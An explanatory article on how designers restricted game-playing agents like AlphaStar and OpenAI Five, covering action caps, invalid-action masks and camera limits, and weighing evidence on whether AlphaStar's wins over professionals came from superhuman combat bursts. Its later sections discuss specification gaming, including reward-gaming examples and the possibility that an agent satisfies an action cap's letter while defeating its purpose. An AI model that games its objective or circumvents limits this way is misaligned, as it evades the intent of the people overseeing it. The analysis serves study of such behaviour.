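# Interface and Action-Space Restrictions on Game-Playing AI: AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Invalid-Action Masking

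## What do designers restrict, and why?

In the late 2010s, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat professionals at Dota 2. Both are video games that run in real time. Before either program played a professional, its designers decided what it could see, how quickly and how often it could act, and how much of the full game it would face. These choices affect what a victory means, because a program that clicks thirty times faster than any person may win battles that it planned badly.

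### Two games without turns

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game in which players act simultaneously. Competitive matches are usually between two players, who each play one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the match, which typically lasts about ten minutes. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout. They divide the work into macro, which is running the economy and production, and micro, which is closely controlling units in combat. Both require actions, and a person can perform only so many in a given time, so a player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM).

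Dota 2 sets two teams of five against each other. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, chosen before the match from a pool that held 117 heroes when OpenAI's system played. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers march towards each base, and killing them earns gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger. A match lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the central structure of the other's base. Macro here means collecting gold and choosing where on the map to fight, and micro means timing abilities within a fight. Speed takes a different form than in StarCraft because a player mostly controls one hero, not an army. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the full account of OpenAI Five, treats reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in Dota, and actions per minute as its counterpart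 in StarCraft.

### How an agent plays and learns

An agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about the game and chooses an action. The set of all actions it can choose from is its action space. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five received lists of units and their properties directly from the game, through what is known as a raw interface, instead of a picture of the screen. At every step, AlphaStar chose what to do (move, build, attack), which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before its next observation. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* puts the number of possible choices at roughly 10^26 per step. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions depending on the hero.

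The agent chooses actions using its policy, here a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. This probability is written π(a | s), where a is the action and s is everything the agent has observed so far. Training adjusts the network to make good actions more likely.

AlphaStar's training had two stages. In imitation learning, the network learned to predict what people did next in 971,000 recorded games, which by itself lifted the agent above 84 per cent of ranked human players. In reinforcement learning, the agent played enormous numbers of games, earning +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After each batch, the training procedure raised the probability of actions that had led to better results than expected. The agent played against copies and earlier versions of itself, along with specialist agents trained to find its weaknesses. Training kept the earlier versions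 because simple self-play can cycle, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. To keep the agent close to human play, training also gave it bonuses for following build orders taken from human games and a penalty whenever its probabilities drifted from those of the imitation stage.

OpenAI Five learned from self-play alone, without imitation learning, and played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. It also received rewards during each game for gaining gold, staying healthy and damaging buildings, because learning is slow when the only signal is a win or loss after 20,000 decisions.

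### Limits on the agent, limits on the game, and masks

The word "restriction" covers both limits on the agent, which make it harder for the program to win, and limits on the game, which make it easier. Limits on the agent apply only to the program. An action cap limits how many actions it can take in a given period, a camera makes it choose which part of the map to see in detail, and a reaction delay sets a minimum time between an event and its response. The final AlphaStar had all three, including a cap of 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Limits on the game remove part of it for both sides. OpenAI Five's matches used 17 of the 117 heroes and left out a handful of items.

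Limits on the game apply to both sides but favour the program. Professionals have built their habits on the full game and lose some of the options they rely on, while the agent has trained only on the restricted game and has fewer situations to learn.

Let W(π) be the probability that policy π beats a given opponent. An agent's best possible result is the maximum of W over the policies it is allowed to follow. An action cap removes some of those policies, so the maximum can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. Any agent that wins under a cap could therefore have won without one. Shrinking the hero pool leaves the set of allowed policies unchanged but changes W itself, which becomes the probability of winning a smaller game. A high probability of winning that game guarantees nothing about the full one.

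An invalid-action mask, which belongs in neither group, sets the probability of currently unavailable actions to zero before the agent chooses. For example, the agent cannot choose to cast a hero's spell while it is still recharging. OpenAI Five used such masks, and in its games against the world champions, OG, they left an average of 8.1 kinds of action available at each step, out of at most 30. A correct mask removes only actions that would have done nothing, so it reduces the time the learner spends on them without changing the best achievable result or helping the opponent. However, some of OpenAI's masks checked whether a valid target was nearby, and somebody had to decide what counted as nearby. A mask that hides an action that would have worked places an unintended limit on the agent.

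### Three reasons to restrict

The most obvious reason to restrict an agent is to compare it fairly with people. Blizzard designed StarCraft around the slowness of human hands and eyes, and Vinyals and colleagues argued that removing this limit changes the nature of the game. Some strategies then stop making sense, such as attacking in two places at once to exploit an opponent who can look at only one of them. The AlphaStar team acknowledged that fairness has no agreed definition in real-time matches between people and machines, so they worked out their limits with professional players and Blizzard employees. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) discuss agents meant to pass for human, and list seemingly unlimited reaction speed and oversight of the whole map among the features that separate bots from people. They add that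 suitable limits differ from game to game, and that an agent stripped of its exact calculations often becomes too weak to convince anyone.

Cost is a second motive for restrictions. OpenAI Five trained for ten months on as many as 1,536 graphics processors at once. Rendering every frame as an image would have multiplied the computing bill many times over, so the agent received data arrays instead. Letting it act only on every fourth frame made the games run faster and also brought its reactions nearer to a person's. The team left out items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra engineering. A limit that seems meant to make the game fairer to humans may be there to save money, in which case the designers may not have tuned it to human ability.

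The remaining motive is to steer the agent's learning towards strategy and away from dexterity. Reward alone cannot do this, because the agent receives +1 for a win whether it planned better or clicked faster, and training reinforces whatever it did before the win. If the agent can act at inhuman speed and speed wins games, training will make it use that speed.

Dexterity is also easier than strategy to learn by trial and error. A slightly better-timed retreat helps within seconds, whereas a new strategy may bring no benefit until thousands of steps have gone right. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has become good with ground troops. Its first attempts to build and use aircraft are clumsy and make it lose more often, so trial and error pushes it back to ground troops.

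The AlphaStar team also tested the action cap with an ablation, an experiment that changes one component to measure its effect. In a reduced set-up with one map and one pairing of races, tightening the cap well below its normal level weakened the agent, as expected, but so did loosening it. Loosening a cap cannot make the best available policy worse, so the loss must come from what the agent learned in the training time it had. The team suggested that the agent may have focused on refining micro instead of learning varied strategies. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the argument above well.

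Designers could seek the same result through the reward, for example by giving the agent a small penalty for every action. They would then have to decide how heavily to weigh actions against winning, and extra reward terms can have unintended effects. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle, hitting the same blocks, instead of racing. Extra reward terms can work, and OpenAI Five's worked fairly well, but a cap on actions avoids having to choose the size of a penalty.

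### Fast bots that lost

Bots for the original StarCraft, the 1998 game that preceded StarCraft II, had long been fast without having good strategy. From 2010 on, programmers entered them in annual competitions. Most used hand-written rules, some with search or a little machine learning added, and sent commands directly to the game. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the first version of its agent, most existing bots performed thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute.

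Strong players have beaten StarCraft bots that act much faster than humans. At Sejong University in Seoul in 2017, the professional Song Byung-gu won every game he played against bots, in 27 minutes altogether. BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reports that one of the bots made 19,000 actions per minute, while top players reach about 600. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" but thought they lost because they were too cautious.

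Weaker players did less well at the same event. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues report in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that a middle-level player lost all three of his games, while a novice lost two and won the third only because a programming bug stopped the bot from finishing. They count three bots, while the BBC counts four. Vinyals and colleagues rated the bots lower, writing that none had defeated even high-level casual players. The two accounts are compatible if "high-level" is read strictly, with the bots able to beat an ordinary amateur but not a good one.

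Good players exploited the bots' rigidity. Čertický and colleagues describe a match in which a person ran a single cheap unit past a bot's army and led the whole army on a chase around the map, which gave the person time to prepare the final attack. In *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (2018), Kim, Kim and colleagues had 45 people of three skill levels play against 18 leading bots dating from 2011 to 2015. The 2015 bots took the top five places when the bots played each other, but the human players judged that the bots had improved little over those years of competition.

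Speed can still be a problem, and its advantage showed up early in a contest limited to micro. In EIS Blog's *Man vs Bot*, a keen amateur describes playing the winners of the first StarCraft competition and losing two fights out of three to the micro specialist when both sides had Dragoons, a type of ranged unit. Those early bots were fast but lacked a good strategy. A learning agent that starts from human strategy may have both, which would make it hard to tell whether speed or strategy is winning the games.

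### What gaming a restriction would mean

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that literally satisfies an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. They use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward, and on that reading an action cap is also part of the specification.

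An action cap limits how many actions an agent can take in a given stretch of time, and the software that enforces it makes the limit impossible to exceed. The cap's purpose is less precise, perhaps to keep the agent from winning by doing what no human hand could do. An agent could obey the cap and still win that way. It might act little during quiet minutes and use the saved actions in the two seconds that decide a battle, or make each action more precise than a mouse allows. A camera limit can be exploited in a similar way if useful information still reaches the agent from outside the camera's view. The agent needs no intention to cheat, because training favours whatever wins, including behaviour that obeys a limit but defeats its purpose.

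Human players also save their actions for when they matter most. Professionals click fastest in battles, and nobody calls that an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from the flipped block to Move 37, the celebrated move with which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised experts, and that there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. To judge whether an agent gamed a cap, we therefore need to know what the designers meant the cap to prevent, and we need a record of what the agent did in the few seconds when a fight was decided, because an average over the whole match will hide this.

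## Did AlphaStar beat professionals in January 2019 by being faster?

A StarCraft II replay file lists every command each player gave, and the game can replay the whole match from that list. DeepMind released the replays of AlphaStar's first matches against professionals in January 2019, and viewers were soon counting the agent's clicks second by second.

### Ten games in December

AlphaStar beat two professionals from Team Liquid, each by five games to none. It beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) on 19 December. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa won a game against a newer agent that had to move the camera.

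Both series were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, Catalyst. TLO normally plays Zerg, although he played Protoss at the level of Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. He also faced stronger agents, which had trained for longer. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) calculated from DeepMind's training results that the agents that beat TLO lost 94 per cent of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. The MaNa series is therefore much better evidence of AlphaStar's strength.

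DeepMind fielded a different agent in each game, so neither man met the same opponent twice. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a match report on a StarCraft community site, describes some agents massing Stalkers, a ranged walking unit that can teleport a short distance, and another massing Disruptors, which fire slow explosive charges. Professionals usually learn an opponent's habits over a series, but these two had no chance to. This disadvantage, which is unrelated to speed, may explain part of the lopsided score.

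### A cap with four windows

The agents played under an action cap, which the AlphaStar team described in an online Q&A the day after the broadcast. The cap limited how many actions an agent could take within each of four lengths of time, and the software ignored any action that went over a limit.

| Length of time | Maximum rate (APM) | Actions this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
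| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The team took these values from statistics on human play and consulted TLO and Blizzard about speed. The limit over a full minute looks modest, since Scientific American reports that professionals play at more than 300 actions per minute (APM). The shorter windows allow much faster bursts. The five-second limit caps the total at 50 actions but not their spacing, so it would allow all 50 within one second, a rate of 3,000 APM. However, the game advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds. If the January agents took at most one action per step, as the later AlphaStar did, 50 actions would take at least 2.25 seconds, which is still a rate of about 1,330 APM.

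The agent could also sustain 600 APM for ten seconds, long enough to decide many StarCraft battles, by taking 50 actions in each of two consecutive five-second periods. It would then have used up the 100 actions allowed in 15 seconds and would have to stop for the next five. After that, the 30-second limit would leave it 60 actions for the following 15 seconds, or 240 APM.

AlphaStar also controlled its own pace by choosing, with each action, how long to wait before the next. It first learned these waits by imitating human games, so it clicked at roughly a human rate. Reinforcement learning then lengthened or shortened the waits depending on what won, so the agent could learn to save its allowance of actions for battles without being rewarded specifically for doing so.

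The agent did not have to hold back many actions before a burst, though. If it acts at a steady rate and then at 600 APM for five seconds, the burst uses 50 of the 160 actions allowed in 30 seconds. That leaves 110 for the 25 seconds before it, or 264 APM. The other two limits are looser, allowing a steady 300 APM over the 15-second window and about 273 over the minute. An agent playing at 260 APM, not far below its long-run limit, could therefore more than double its speed when a fight began. Only a full ten-second burst requires much restraint, because the agent cannot act for the five seconds before it or the five seconds after. The agent also could not build up a large reserve, because no limit covers more than a minute, so resting for five minutes allows no more actions than resting for one.

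### Why the game's counter passed 1,000

Viewers of the matches saw the game's APM display climb far above 600. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who followed professional StarCraft, reports that it sometimes showed 900 or even 1,500 during AlphaStar's bursts, well beyond anything he had seen from a person. To many people, the cap seemed to have failed or never been switched on.

The game's display can show a rate above the agent's cap because the two count actions differently. Blizzard's counter scores an order with a target, such as attacking a particular unit, as two actions, selecting units as one and moving the camera as zero. A single AlphaStar action combines a selection, an order and a target, so it counts as up to three on the game's display, as DeepMind noted when it described the later agent in October 2019. The display averages the last five seconds, so an agent that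 used all 50 of its permitted actions in that time could register 150, or 1,800 APM. A reading of 1,500 corresponds to at least 500 agent actions per minute, which is within the cap.

Blizzard's scoring can explain how AlphaStar showed 1,500 actions per minute without breaking its cap of 600. It cannot explain why no human player reached 1,500 in a fight, because the counter scores people the same way. When MaNa selected a Stalker and gave it a targeted attack order, the counter also credited him with three actions.

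The game also reports effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out actions that change nothing, such as selecting a unit that is already selected. The AlphaStar team noted that its agents' EPM was much lower than their APM because the agents had learned from human players to repeat move orders. Such repetition raises the APM of both the agents and the human players.

### Averages and bursts

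In its announcement, DeepMind compared the players' average actions per minute (APM) over the matches. AlphaStar averaged 277, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. On those figures AlphaStar looks like the slowest of the three, and DeepMind presented it that way, adding only that its actions might be more precise.

Much of TLO's 678 APM came from his keyboard set-up. On 29 January DeepMind added a clarification to the chart's caption, explaining that he used rapid-fire hot-keys, which repeat a command for as long as the player holds the key down, and key bindings that generated extra actions whenever he regrouped his units. Korzekwa notes that a player who changes the computer's settings can get more than 100 key repeats a second, or 6,000 APM, from one finger. DeepMind also acknowledged in the caption that AlphaStar's effective APM bursts were "sometimes higher than both players". Because TLO's figure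 was inflated, only MaNa's was a fair comparison. Irpan observed that MaNa's average was higher than AlphaStar's, but that AlphaStar's distribution had a longer tail, with more time spent at very high rates.

Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, examined the replays to see what the players were doing at their fastest. Using the replay-analysis program Scelight, he found that AlphaStar averaged 180 APM in the second game against MaNa, who averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615. His figures differ from DeepMind's because he counted a single game with a different tool, but AlphaStar again looks slower on every measure.

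The lists of commands show that MaNa's peak came from idle tapping and AlphaStar's from precise fighting. MaNa hit his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. Korzekwa could only guess why, and suggested that MaNa was perhaps keeping his fingers warm. AlphaStar hit its peak near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them out of exposed positions, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies, used a special ability to lift some enemies helplessly off the ground, and then attacked the workers.

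He then tried to measure how fast human players act in combat. He asked users of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays featuring them, 15 of which he could use. For each player, he noted the three fastest five-second stretches, watched each one to judge whether the player was mainly in combat, and added two to four more stretches from battles. He did much the same for AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

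Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. Their speed was higher outside combat because many of the quickest human bursts need no aim. In one ten-second burst at 600 APM by the leading player Serral, about a third of the actions came from holding down a key to produce new units. The higher combat peaks also included production orders and redundant clicks. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat commands alone. The slowest winner he found peaked at 215 APM in combat.

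In the MaNa series, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and in six of those cases it held more than 500 for longer than five seconds. Even in the game where it needed the least speed, it peaked just below 500. It made no misclicks or redundant clicks. Korzekwa concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the outcome and that AlphaStar probably won because of it, though he thought the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics supposed.

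He acknowledged several weaknesses in his method. He is not a StarCraft expert, and he judged by eye which stretches counted as combat. Scelight seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, a large error for five-second windows. It also left some actions out of its count. The window length was fairly arbitrary, and a few forum users had suggested the players. He may also have missed a higher combat peak by the winner who reached 215.

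Most of these problems blur the comparison without favouring either side, but two bias it in opposite directions. Korzekwa picked players for being fast, so his human figures are probably high for professionals in general, and the gap is, if anything, understated. He also discounted the fastest human fights because they included production orders, yet AlphaStar's own peak in the second game included a few orders back at its base. A stricter count would lower AlphaStar's bursts somewhat, but it would have to remove a good deal to bring 500 down to 350.

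### The spam-click argument

Aleksi Pietikäinen proposed an explanation for the loose cap in an essay that Boing Boing summarised. People make many clicks that achieve nothing, known as spam-clicking, and AlphaStar copied this habit in imitation learning. Under a tight cap, the useless clicks would use up the agent's allowance and leave too few actions for it to learn to fight. He suggested that DeepMind wanted a human-like limit, found that the agent could not unlearn the spam, and raised the cap until there were enough actions for both spamming and fighting. In battle, the agent could then use its whole allowance on useful clicks. He thought DeepMind most likely knew that it had not held the agent to human physical limits.

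Some evidence supports parts of this. The team confirmed that its agents repeated move orders. Training also penalized agents for drifting from the behavior they had learned by imitation, which would tend to preserve pointless human habits along with useful ones. When DeepMind tightened the cap for the later agent, it counted only non-duplicate actions. That rule would make sense if repeated clicks had been using up the budget, but also if they hadn't.

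Readers of the essay replied that DeepMind could easily have dealt with the spam by giving the agent a tiny penalty for every click, or by deleting clicks that changed nothing from the human games before training. If either would have worked, DeepMind did not have to loosen the cap because of spam. The later agent also weakens Pietikäinen's argument, because it too began by imitating human replays and still reached Grandmaster under a much stricter limit.

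Another objection is that spam, meaning repeated orders, cannot win a fight. To the extent that AlphaStar's bursts consisted of spam, the agent was slower than its measured action rate, and the matches were fairer than they looked. But Korzekwa found no spam in the bursts he examined, which suggests that the agent had largely dropped the habit, at least in battle. Pietikäinen's account then needs an agent that spams in quiet periods and stops when fighting starts. That is possible, but it weakens the claim that the agent could not unlearn the behaviour.

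The cap may instead be loose because the team based it on players' speed over whole games, including spam clicking outside combat. The team said that it took the limits from human statistics. The fastest five seconds in a human game usually fall outside combat, where Korzekwa found professionals reaching 550 to 600 APM, and the five-second limit was 600. Spam could have raised the cap this way even if AlphaStar had never copied a useless click. This explanation also does not require Pietikäinen's assumption that DeepMind tried a tighter cap and had to abandon it. Neither DeepMind's announcement nor the later paper by Vinyals and colleagues mentions such an attempt.

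### Decisions or clicks?

DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's success in the matches to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making, rather than superior click-rate", and ruled out faster reactions and the raw interface. It based this on the agent's lower average APM, its reaction delay, and the high rating of a new agent that used a camera.

Only the first of these concerns click rate, and an average over a whole match cannot rule out an advantage that lasts five seconds at a time. The camera agent's rating came from an internal leaderboard of games between AlphaStar agents. If both agents in those games could burst to 600 APM, the ratings would not show how much the bursts helped against a person. DeepMind kept its conclusion after adding the clarification about bursts, although the clarification removed most of the support for it.

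Other evidence supports DeepMind's view better. Irpan points out that older bots had lost despite their speed, and adds that good micro consists largely of decisions, such as when to engage, when to pull back, and where the rest of the enemy army is likely to be. He found AlphaStar's judgement about when to advance and retreat impressive in its own right. AlphaStar also had habits unrelated to speed, such as building workers well past the point where professionals usually stop. This delayed its first new base but made losing a few workers to a raid less damaging. TLO said that it had shown him strategies he had not thought of, and MaNa remarked on its "very human style of gameplay".

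The fourth game against MaNa shows why such evidence cannot settle the question. AlphaStar built a large force of Stalkers, and MaNa responded with Immortals, the unit that normally beats them. AlphaStar won by sending its Stalkers in to fire and teleporting them out again until no Immortals were left. Massing Stalkers would have been a poor decision for a human player, but it worked for AlphaStar because nobody else could control Stalkers as it did. Irpan suspected that the build might be viable only with superhuman micro. The agent's speed during training shaped its strategy, so discounting the fast clicks does not isolate its judgement. Without the bursts it would have needed a different plan, and nobody knows how good that plan would have been.

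In a comment on the LessWrong post of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player rejected the distinction. He argued that human fingers are fast enough, as MaNa's idle tapping proves, and that players fight slowly because they need time to work out what to do. In his view, professionals differ from amateurs in how fast they can work out the right move, and AlphaStar does it faster still. He compared this to losing at speed chess against a chess program, where nobody blames the time it takes to move the pieces. He thought an agent with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control would make largely the same "inhuman" plays.

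If he is right, winning by speed and winning by decisions are the same thing in StarCraft, and DeepMind's inference is half correct. But MaNa's tapping is weak support for the claim about fingers. Switching between two groups of units takes two keys and no aim, whereas picking one damaged Stalker out of a moving crowd takes an accurate mouse movement. Serral's fastest burst was easy on the hands for a similar reason. Another commenter pointed out that even at equal action rates, the agent would never misclick or grab the wrong unit in a busy fight. AlphaStar named its units and targets directly, without a mouse. Some of its advantage was therefore physical, which the cap was supposed to prevent, and it is impossible to tell how much from the replays.

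The evidence goes against DeepMind's inference as stated. AlphaStar needed good decisions to come close to beating a professional, but it had a burst of about 500 APM in every game it won against MaNa, and in at least one of them its whole army depended on that kind of control. We don't know how many games it would have won at human combat speed. DeepMind could have tested this by limiting the same agents to 29 actions in any five seconds (about 350 APM) instead of 50, and playing MaNa again. Instead, it moved on to a new agent. Vinyals and colleagues later described the January version as "less restricted in how often it could act", and TLO, by then a co-author, wrote that the new limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the one in the January show match.

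### Did the agent game the cap?

Judged by their result, the January matches fit what Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming. AlphaStar obeyed the cap but still had superhuman abilities in combat, which the cap was fairly clearly meant to prevent. DeepMind's announcement had listed "giving systems superhuman capabilities" among the shortcuts behind earlier StarCraft results, and it offered AlphaStar's low APM as a sign that this system was different. Irpan thought this was why people were so angry. DeepMind had said that the agent played within human limits, and viewers took that to mean it would do nothing a person could not, but then they saw it do things no person could. He suspected that they would have minded less if it had used thousands of APM throughout and DeepMind had said so.

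The evidence that the agent learned to get around the cap is weaker. Korzekwa thought that AlphaStar seemed to save many of its limited actions for the critical moment. The replays fit that, with low activity in quiet periods and peaks in battle, and the agent's learned waiting time made it possible. Simple imitation is unlikely to explain the bursts, since people fight at 200 to 350 APM and the agent went well above that.

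AlphaStar may have learned to act fast only in fights and been slow the rest of the time because it had little to do, not because it was saving actions. Its recorded bursts appear to have stayed below the cap of 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds. The highest reading that Irpan reports is 1,500 on the game's counter, which equals 500 agent APM if the game counted each action three times. Korzekwa's tool also gave combat peaks of around 500. Neither figure is exact enough to rule out that the agent sometimes reached the cap. At an average below 264 APM, the agent could make a five-second burst without saving up actions first, and in the second game it averaged 180.

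Three kinds of evidence would help to distinguish hoarding actions from mere quickness, but DeepMind published none of them for the January agents. A count of dropped actions would show how often the cap blocked the agent's choices. The agent's waiting times before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had made it quieter between fights or only faster during them. The most telling evidence would be an experiment that tightened the one-minute limit and left the five-second limit unchanged. An agent that had learned to hoard should do less in quiet periods and keep its bursts, while one that had not would run out of actions in the middle of battles.

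The available evidence suggests that the problem was mostly the action-rate cap, which let AlphaStar fight faster than people do without any clever timing. AlphaStar did fight faster, so it is fair to say that it got around the cap in effect, but the replays do not show that it learned to do so.

The fix depends on which of these is the problem. If the limits are too high, a designer can lower them, but only shorter windows can restrain an agent that saves up actions, because they leave it less room to concentrate them. Irpan suggested doing both, with tighter limits and perhaps a limit for each second. He reasoned that if Stalker micro was a crutch, the agent would have to learn something else, and if it was not, that would be worth knowing too.

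## How much did it matter that AlphaStar did not need a camera?

A StarCraft player's screen shows a small part of the map. The rest appears only on the minimap, a coarse overview that shows units as dots, and a player has to move the camera to a distant dot to learn more about it. The AlphaStar agents that won all ten games in December 2018 did not have to move a camera to see this detail.

### The whole map in one list

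The raw interface listed every unit those agents could see, anywhere on the map, with its type, owner, position, health and other attributes. The "fog of war" still hid enemy units that AlphaStar's own units could not see. DeepMind compared this to playing with a zoomed-out view. The comparison slightly understates the agents' advantage, because a person zoomed out that far would struggle to read the health of dozens of units, while the agents received each value as a number.

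When DeepMind and Blizzard released their StarCraft II research tools, they had earlier called this interface "cheating" for comparisons with humans because it offers significant additional information (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). Their agents at the time received a simplified screen and a minimap, with unit types and health visible only on the screen.

DeepMind gave up the camera mostly to save computation. After the January 2019 broadcast, the AlphaStar team explained that a game takes about 1,000 agent actions without camera moves and two to three times as many with them. The increase is roughly similar in human games. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues found that moving the camera was the most common action across 800,000 human games, at 43 per cent of the total. At that share, a game with 1,000 other actions would have about 1,750 in all.

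An agent that doesn't have to move a camera can spend its whole action allowance on orders. The published figures for actions per minute (APM) don't reflect this difference, because the game's counter doesn't include camera moves. MaNa's average of 390 APM therefore leaves out the camera moves he made to see what was going on, which AlphaStar didn't need to make.

Not needing a camera helps most when a player fights in two places. Suppose one group of Stalkers attacks the enemy's main base and another attacks an outlying base. A person can see the health of the units in only one fight at a time. To save a damaged Stalker in the other, the player must suspect trouble, move the camera, find the unit, click on it and order it back, and by then the first fight has changed. The agent received the health of every Stalker in both fights in a single observation and could order any of them back with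 one action, so it could fight better in both places without acting faster than a person.

AlphaStar did this against MaNa, when it controlled Stalkers on three fronts at once. Korzekwa could not tell how large the advantage was, but thought it was probably significant. He also surveyed 20 friends and colleagues, who rated camera control and peak APM as the two most important factors in MaNa's defeat. The survey shows what interested viewers believed, and Korzekwa did not claim that it showed more.

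### Thirty switches a minute

DeepMind responded to this concern by reporting that its agents "switched context" about 30 times per minute, much as MaNa and TLO did. It took this as a sign that the agents had an implicit focus of attention even though nothing forced them to have one. DeepMind did not define a context switch, but presumably meant switching from acting in one part of the map to another.

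This figure describes where the agent acted, so it doesn't address the complaint about what the agent knew. A professional who turns to a new place every two seconds often does so to find out whether anything needs doing there. AlphaStar already knew, so it could switch only to places where an order would help. The figure is also an average over the match, so, like average APM, it could hide much faster switching during a battle. And because the agents had learned from human games, they may have kept the habit of giving several orders in one place before moving on, whether or not they needed to.

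The measured rate of 30 switches a minute rules out an agent that scattered its orders across the whole map throughout the game. It is still consistent with the advantage in the two-base attack, because an agent that alternated between two fights every two seconds would also switch 30 times a minute.

### The game MaNa won

DeepMind's better evidence came from a second version of AlphaStar, which it built after the December matches. This version chose when and where to move a camera, perceived only what was on screen, and could aim its actions only at places in view. DeepMind trained it for seven days against the existing league of AlphaStar agents, alongside a new agent that kept the raw interface. Both passed a match-making rating (MMR) of 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, with the camera agent slightly behind. DeepMind estimated that the agents that had beaten MaNa were just under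 7,000.

MaNa then beat the camera agent in the live exhibition game. The agent massed Stalkers, as one of its predecessors had. MaNa raided its base with units carried in a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and the agent responded badly. Meanwhile, he built an army of Immortals that overpowered the Stalkers.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* told readers to bear in mind that AlphaStar lost after DeepMind disabled one of its superhuman advantages. That is true, but one game is weak evidence that the advantage mattered. An agent that beat MaNa four times in five would still lose one game in five, while an evenly matched agent would lose one in two. The loss was therefore only 2.5 times as likely for an evenly matched agent as for a dominant one.

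Korzekwa suspected that the agent lost mainly because it struggled with the camera and needed more training. He also considered that all the AlphaStar agents may have had exploitable flaws, which MaNa had worked out by his sixth game.

The evidence that the camera mattered comes from how the agent played with it. Korzekwa thought this agent was worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. An agent with a camera has to remember what is happening elsewhere, which makes it more vulnerable to raids. But Korzekwa was comparing one game with five games by five other agents, whose styles also varied a good deal.

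In support of the training explanation, Korzekwa pointed out that the camera agent had trained for only as long as the agents that beat TLO, which were much weaker than the ones that beat MaNa. But days of training may be a misleading measure, because the camera agent practised against a league that already contained strong opponents. DeepMind also rated it level with the agents that had won 5–0. If those ratings are right, the camera agent was not undertrained, and DeepMind's remark that it had trained for "just 7 days" does not explain much. If they did not reflect a serious weakness, the nearly equal ratings of the camera and raw agents are poor evidence that the camera made no difference against people.

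The internal ratings could easily have failed to reveal a weakness, because an agent that plays only other agents learns to defend only against the tactics they use. If no agent in the league raided with transports as MaNa did, neither training nor the leaderboard would have exposed the problem. An internal rating of 7,000 also seems not to be equivalent to 7,000 on the public ladder, where the best of the final AlphaStar agents later reached 6,275 after 44 days of training, though under tighter limits.

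This makes an old flaw more plausible than Korzekwa's ranking suggests. He noticed similar mistakes in replays of games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar online in mid-2019. The agents trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks, and stuck with tactics that were failing. However, those agents also used a camera, so their mistakes do not show that the December agents would have made them. MaNa faced a new agent in each December game, so he had little chance to find such flaws.

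The most likely account combines these explanations. Training against other agents may have left AlphaStar unprepared for raids, and the camera then made the raids harder to handle. DeepMind had also trained a raw-interface agent for the same seven days, so it could have measured how much of the trouble came from the camera by having MaNa try the same raids on that agent over more than one game. It published no such match.

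### The camera in the published AlphaStar

The final AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues described in October 2019, had to use a camera in every game. It still received a list of units through the raw interface, but the list gave full details of enemy units only inside a movable rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. For an enemy outside the rectangle, the agent received the owner, the position and a "display type", which marks, for example, a building remembered from an earlier sighting, but not the unit's actual type or health. This was about as much as a human player could learn from a dot on the minimap. The agent could target enemy units and place buildings only within the camera view.

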